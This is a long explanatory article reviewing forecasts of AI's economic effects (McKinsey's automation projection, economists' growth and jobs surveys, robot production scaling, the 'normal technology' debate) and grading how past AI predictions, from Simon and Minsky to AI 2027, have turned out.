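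### McKinsey's midpoint of 2045

In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey published a projection that happens to share Kurzweil's date, though it has nothing to do with brain interfaces. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* projected that machines would take over half of the time people then spent on work activities at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey built the projection in steps:

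1. It divided about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities, such as preparing tests or talking to colleagues about plans.
2. It estimated when technology would reach the level of human skill that each activity needs.
3. It added time for companies to turn that ability into a working product.
4. It assumed that employers would wait until the product cost less than the worker, which happens sooner where wages are high.
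5. It added the time that earlier technologies had taken to spread.

The midpoint is halfway between the early and late scenarios, so it is not a median forecast. Before ChatGPT, the same method gave a range of 2035 to 2070 and a midpoint of 2053. Progress in language accounts for much of the change. McKinsey had expected machines to match the median person's understanding of language in 2027 at the earliest, but moved that earliest date to 2023.

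McKinsey also estimated in 2023 that existing technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60 to 70% of employees' time. By McKinsey's own account, then, it was already technically possible to automate half of all work, and the 22 years to 2045 were almost entirely a forecast of adoption. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) put the technical potential at 57% of US work hours, 44% for software agents and 13% for robots. The 2023 figure covered workers worldwide, so the lower number doesn't mean the technology got worse. Yee and colleagues still thought adoption might take decades. As late as 2023, only about one company in five ran most of its software in the cloud, although cloud computing had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

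Better models since then shorten the second step and falling prices shorten the fourth, but both do less to shorten the fifth. Automating half of work is also much easier than automating every occupation, for which the latest survey of AI researchers gives a date of 2098.

### Economists' forecasts of growth and jobs

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked economists and other groups to forecast the US economy. Respondents gave an overall forecast and then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecasts were:

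| Measure | 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth a year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that doesn't come from extra workers or machines, so better technology should show up there. Even one percentage point of growth adds up, and by 2050 the economy would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in the overall forecast.

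Much of the fall in the number of people working comes from an aging population. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which 59.2% of adults are in the labor force in 2050. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

AI specialists in the same survey expected growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. In the summer of 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 5% growth for advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The experts expected close to 6% for developing economies, no faster than those economies grew in the 2000s. Some panelists feared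 that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Economic models' estimates also vary widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while the OECD's estimate for highly exposed countries is 0.4 to 1.3 points. Such models usually multiply the share of tasks that AI can do by the saving on each task. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts that share at around half in relatively well-paid occupations such as programming and engineering, and much lower in the lowest-paid ones. Estimates based on the tasks AI can do today will be too low if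 AI learns to do many more.

So far, the US figures look more like the economists' overall forecast than their rapid scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Axios reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, which is faster than the economists expect even under rapid AI progress. But this is one quarter, whereas their forecasts are five-year averages. Part of the growth also came from building data centres, which raises GDP whether or not they later make anyone more productive.

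Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reports. That is about 2% of the 10 million jobs in the economists' rapid scenario. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its earlier trend. The layoff count is rough because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because it excludes jobs they never advertise.

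Those missing jobs may matter most to young people. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts expect the share of new hires with little experience at the largest technology companies to stay close to its present low level.

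### Explosive growth and the slowest task

Companies can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. The case for much faster growth starts from the idea that this limit would disappear if AI and robots could do all the work, because companies could then build workers too.

Suppose machines do all the work, and the stock of machines is worth three years of output. If their owners reinvest 45% of output, they add 15% to the stock each year. If 5% wears out each year, the stock and output both grow by 10% a year. Now suppose AI researchers find ways to make each machine twice as productive. The same rate of reinvestment then adds 30% a year, and growth rises to 25%. Karger and colleagues cite Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's review of models with this kind of feedback, in which growth keeps speeding up. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay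 Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor.

The main reply is that an economy needs many things at once, so the ones that improve most slowly limit its growth. Economists call the resulting rise in the relative price of slow-improving services Baumol's cost disease. For example, an economy might start by dividing its working time equally between software and nursing care, with people always wanting the two in the same proportion. If AI raises productivity by 20% a year in software but only 1% in nursing, total output grows by 9.7% in the first year, 3.5% in the eleventh and 1.5% in the twenty-first. By then, 97% of working time goes to nursing because software needs so little.

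People may accept more software in place of some nursing, which would keep growth higher for longer. Nursing would also stop limiting growth if robots learned to do it. The argument is therefore mostly about whether AI will remain unable to do some essential work. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent now matches professionals on 41% of freelance projects, but all of those projects are done on a computer.

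This makes the economists' rapid scenario puzzling, because it includes robots that can help in any home or factory but growth of only 3.5%. Economists mostly explained this by slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an aging population. These are good reasons to expect a delay of some years, but weaker reasons to expect ordinary growth in 2050, twenty years after machines have become able to do most work for the price of human labor.

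### Robots, factories and laboratories

Even if someone invented a robot tomorrow that could do most manual work, factories would still need time to build it in large numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long this would take. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. That rate is a poor guide to future growth because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

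Denain and Rivière assume that demand for capable robots takes off at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. They would also run short of reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and current world output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison. Denain and Rivière conclude that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively.

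Billions of people do physical work, so 10 million robots would replace only a small fraction of them. If factories built 10 million robots in 2031 and doubled their output every year, total production would pass one billion during 2037. No industry has sustained such growth at that scale. However, robots that help build other robots, which Denain and Rivière leave out, could speed up production after the first few waves.

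The physical steps differ greatly in length:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Build a robot factory in China | 6 to 9 months at best, usually 10 to 12 |
| Convert an American car plant to make robots | 6 to 10 months |
| Build a new factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Build a chip factory with its machines and power supply | usually several years |
| Create the US synthetic rubber industry in the Second World War | 4 years |

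Chip factories take longer to build partly because they need clean rooms and work to tolerances measured in nanometres. Reducer factories need neither, so they can expand much faster. An intelligence explosion that needed more chips would therefore be delayed longer than one that needed more robots.

These estimates all assume robots good enough to be worth building. Yee and colleagues report that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge and still lack dexterity. They put the cost of advanced models that are safe around people at $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and think it would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for wide use. Forecasters on Metaculus are more hopeful. They give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. Both could be right, since a cheap robot that learns some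 tasks from video may still be too clumsy to replace a worker. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) names high-quality training data as one of the main influences on how fast robots improve.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, expects much longer delays. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid demonstration, about twenty more for software to spread, longer for hardware, and over fifty years of large-scale use before a technology reshapes the economy. Brooks saw a talk in 1987 about a self-driving car on a German motorway and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012, but in 2026 Waymo still had only a tiny share of San Francisco's cars. He does not expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available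 before 2030, but hopes for them by 2040.

His examples show that a good demonstration can precede a useful product by decades. They are weaker evidence about software, which can spread as quickly as ChatGPT did. Robots may also improve faster than self-driving cars did if they can use general AI models, which did not exist for most of the time self-driving cars were being developed.

Yee and colleagues describe a drug company that used AI to cut the staff time needed for the first draft of a clinical study report by nearly 60%. This and other changes brought its drugs to market only weeks sooner, because most of the wait is for the patients in the trial. LEAP's median expert expects AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and superforecasters expect 45%.

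New treatments also have to reach patients. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's summer survey expected these diseases to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Many panelists doubted that new drugs would account for most of the difference, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing drugs from the people who need them.

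### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built a general theory from such delays. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan describes four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Next, early users learn what to do with it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the least predictable because it requires many people to change together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages of the delay are obvious.

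Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. On their blog, AI as Normal Technology, they add that self-improving AI would not change this, since an AI cannot remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. They say that their view does not depend on progress stalling, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it. Evidence against their view would therefore have to come from how AI is deployed, for example if a regulated industry handed most of its work to AI within a few years.

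They have made one prediction about AI's ability that people can test sooner. They expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. AI systems already match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which weakens this prediction, though a team that uses AI itself might still keep up.

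The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing both the slow spread of advanced AI and the idea of strict speed limits. In November 2025, however, the two groups found much to agree on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, including learning new tasks and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because when AI takes over one task, people will move to another and something else will limit how fast the work gets done. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, because it would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks.

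Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from long use in the real world, and they expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecasts strong AGI soon after AI automates AI research.

Some of the common ground has since disappeared. In 2025 both groups thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029. A year later, the *AI 2027* group gave a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, and AI had already solved open problems in mathematics and physics. Another shared expectation has held up better. No one in either group would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight in 2029, because a system can be excellent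 on average and still make mistakes that no travel agent would.

### Whether an explosion would make much difference

The economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion may matter less than people think. He argued that an explosion will happen if it is possible, because governments might slow AI down but could not stop it everywhere. He added that halving the pace of progress would only delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also argued that, even without an explosion, AI is improving so quickly that it will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

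His third reason is that companies in an industry tend to ignore a new technology until it becomes good and cheap enough for their purposes, and then adopt it quickly. The industry's productivity jumps and soon levels off. Smith cites studies that found this pattern with electricity and computer-controlled machines, and calls the results "little local Singularities". Steady progress in AI could therefore cause sudden changes in one industry after another. A sudden leap in AI might also do nothing for an industry if AI was already good and cheap enough for it.

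The first argument is weaker than Smith suggests, because five extra years could be valuable if people used them to make AI safer. His reply that safety research could not keep up with an explosion is a guess about research that nobody has done yet. The third argument is more persuasive, and it explains how AI could solve famous problems in mathematics while national productivity grows by an ordinary 2.1%. But the speed of AI progress affects how many industries cross their thresholds at the same time. If accountants, programmers and call-centre staff lose their jobs in different decades, most can look for work in industries that AI has not yet reached, but far fewer such industries will be left to hire them if they all lose their jobs within two years.

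## How earlier forecasts have turned out

The famous AI forecasts of the twentieth century mostly named dates that were too early. Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, especially in mathematics.

### Dates that came too soon

Critics most often quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced it to 1960. In the surrounding passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough surroundings and in face-to-face service, so he may not have meant that machines would replace workers altogether. The forecast was still wrong, because no machine in 1980 could do most human work. Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion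 within ten years, but it took forty.

The most extreme quotation of the period is probably false. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that forecast was also wrong, but it was much less reckless.

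In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would bring an explosion in science in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years his best guess moved sixteen years later, and none of the three forecasts came true by its date.

These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of the computer scientists wrongly expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years. Another 42% expected it to take more than fifty years, until after 2022, and they may turn out to be right. Muehlhauser concludes that later writers often exaggerate the hype of the period, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

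Vinge's forecast range of 2005 to 2030 still has four years left. In another version of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he explains that he gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists him as wrong as of 2023 because he also wrote "within thirty years", but the range is the fairer test because it is explicit.

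Several dates from company leaders have also passed. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Elon Musk forecast smarter-than-human AI for 2025 and, when that failed, repeated the forecast for 2026. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank said in 2017 that computers would beat people on IQ tests within a year. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg set Facebook a goal of surpassing human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. The company could reasonably claim to have met part of that goal, but vision remained a weak point for AI generally. The United Nations University notes that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

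Whether a forecast failed sometimes depends on what the grader counts. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks the forecast wrong because the United States now has more radiologists. This growth shows that his advice on training was bad, but it is weak evidence about whether people or programs read scans more accurately.

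The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, grades every forecast it has published. Its record therefore shows how often its forecasts fail, unlike a collection of failures, which leaves out the forecasts that came true. By the report's own grading, of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 did not. Through the 2024 edition, its forecasts did best on what companies would build and sell (75%, with half credit for partial success) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Many of the misses came true after their one-year deadline. In 2023, for instance, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which took longer to happen.

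### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

One popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters want the technology to arrive in time to benefit them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each colleague's predicted date was around the time they would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law. Kurzweil is an obvious candidate for this bias, since he expects AI to help people, himself included, live much longer.

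Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, under which people's predicted dates for human-level AI should bunch around the year they are expected to die. Their database held 95 dated predictions, and they could estimate the forecaster's year of death for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of that date. If the predictions had been spread evenly across the sixty years around each person's expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that range, so any effect is small.

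The test could miss this bias, because a forecaster who hopes that AI will save them would be happy with any date comfortably before their death, and such dates count against the strict form of the law. Still, AI Impacts judges in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that the bias probably has little effect on forecasts of human-level AI. It considers selection more important, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts. It expects this to make the median forecast earlier, though by less than a few decades.

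Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they thought it showed whether the forecaster was an expert. Good and Kurzweil therefore ended up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, which doesn't affect the lifetime test.

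Armstrong found clear differences between groups when he sorted the predictions by profession instead. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The joke therefore applies mostly to people whose careers or reputations already depended on AGI.

A forecast that always puts AI twenty years away moves one year later every year. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 and found that the forecast dates for single tasks had moved three years later in six years, about half that rate. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier instead, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. Eighteen years is within the range that many failed predictions gave, but the survey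 estimate reached it by falling from a much higher figure.

### Tasks that AI managed early

Alexander also checked 32 of the surveys' tasks against events up to 2023. The table shows some of them, with the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing each one. The date for theorems reflects events after 2023.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
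| Win at World Series of Poker level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |
| Write a song that reaches the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | not by 2023 |
| Write a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's | 2026 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
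| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates that were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Those surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were too late for nine tasks and too early for none. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. Some of the 2022 answers were not really forecasts, because AI had already won at poker and written simple code when the researchers replied. A fairer test is the five tasks that AI first achieved with ChatGPT, three months after the survey ended. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

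The forecasters were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do a task and whether it had done it. They expected AI to beat people at Angry Birds first, but people still held the record in 2023. This makes the errors hard to correct for, since moving all the dates earlier would have improved the forecast for essays but worsened the one for laundry. The predicted dates for the two song milestones are only now arriving.

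Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In July 2025, an AI system first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and subject experts had given it 8.6%.

Research mathematics followed within about a year. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. Three years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding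 AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He found the proof with Claude. It is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to show why nobody can predict when a breakthrough that needs a new insight will come. They thought the problem's age suggested that a solution was probably not close. Their other example, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it was still open in early December. But many problems besides the Riemann hypothesis have been resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count on LessWrong, lists 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months.

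The LEAP panel had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of its experts gave a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. A common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 81% scores 0.04, and 30% scores 0.49. One result is not enough to tell who forecasts better, because things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. But it counts against the more cautious quarter, particularly since the event came fourteen years before the deadline.

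LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizons became outdated even faster. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was partly bad luck, since a single model doubled the record. But the same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Starting from Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach eight hours in late October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in late February 2027 if it doubled every seven.

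Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. According to Epoch AI, 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, predicted AI test results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on the mathematics test FrontierMath (40%, against an actual result of 40.7%), too high on a software-repair test (88% against 81%) and too low on a hacking test (62% against 82%).

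The forecasters were less accurate about what would happen outside the tests. Although they expected fast progress, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

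### Sequoia's chart of 2022

Two months before ChatGPT appeared, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of the investment firm Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI: A Creative New World*. It included a chart predicting when generative models would reach various standards, with question marks after the future years.

| | 2025? | 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | final drafts better than the average person's | final drafts better than professional writers' |
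| Code | a draft product from a written description | a finished product, better than full-time developers' |
| Images | final drafts in fields such as product design and architecture | final drafts better than professional artists' and designers' |
| Video and 3D | second drafts | personalised films and games |

Huang and Grady's forecast for code was good, since by 2025 agents could turn a description into a rough working program. Their forecast for design was too early. In late 2025 the best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which includes architecture and video, was only 2.5%. That rate has since reached 41%, so the forecast may have been early by only a year or two. Their forecast for text is hard to grade because they didn't say how to test whether a draft is "better than the human average".

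The 2030 column for code describes something close to the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. By August 2026, all three of the project's forecasters had median forecasts for its arrival of January 2030 or earlier, though in 2022 the column may have looked like an investor's enthusiasm.

### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project included many numbers in its scenario *AI 2027* so that it could check them later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, concluded that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, thirteen months of the scenario would take twenty months in reality. Other ways of averaging gave figures between 58% and 84%. The highest figure gives heavy weight to computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 individual predictions.

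The single results varied much more than the average:

- On a test of fixing software, they expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- They expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
- They expected the leading company to be worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The lead was two months at most.

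The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo explained in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts that the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected since then, but from a lower level. The scenario put it at 1.9x by the end of 2026. The 1.7x that the group inferred from METR's report on Anthropic in November is close to that, so the grade may improve from its February low to one of the higher ones.

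The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, raised the overall pace to 70–90%, partly because revenue had overtaken the scenario. But the update also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores. The difference between the two grades is therefore not a clean measure of how much events sped up.

The August grading found two clear misses. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The forecasters saw no sign of this, although they were roughly right about how far Chinese models would trail American ones (six months in the story, about four months by one measure). They considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the poll they had chosen to track it showed no increase. They suspect they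 chose the wrong poll, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast AGI by 2027 and has a similar record so far. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions and finds three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

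### What the record can say about general ability

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Research on expertise suggests a reason. Experts judge well when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as Armstrong and Sotala noted in an earlier paper. People who forecast next year's benchmark scores get that feedback every year, but there has never been any for forecasts of superintelligence.

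Success at one task has misled forecasters before. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. The comparison with 2026 is imperfect, because the models that prove theorems also write software and answer letters. But proofs and programs are work that a computer can check, so a correct forecast about the Riemann hypothesis does not show when AI will run a hospital.

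There is even less evidence about an intelligence explosion. Good's dates have passed, and so has Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both were wrong about when such a machine would exist. Since none existed by those dates, their errors are not evidence about what one would do, and no forecast of the explosion itself has been tested.

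Researchers' opinions reflect this lack of evidence. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked them whether it was broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" every time, even though ChatGPT changed researchers' minds about what AI could do and their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved fourteen years earlier over the same period.

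The grades for *AI 2027* have the same limit, because they cover only the part of the scenario in which AI companies grow, coding agents improve and people still do the research. Second Thoughts argues that forecasters who expect an explosion and those who expect a slower, messier path make similar predictions until AI can do nearly everything people can. Eli Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear earlier but will need careful interpretation. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, so the predictions that would distinguish the two views can begin to be checked next year.
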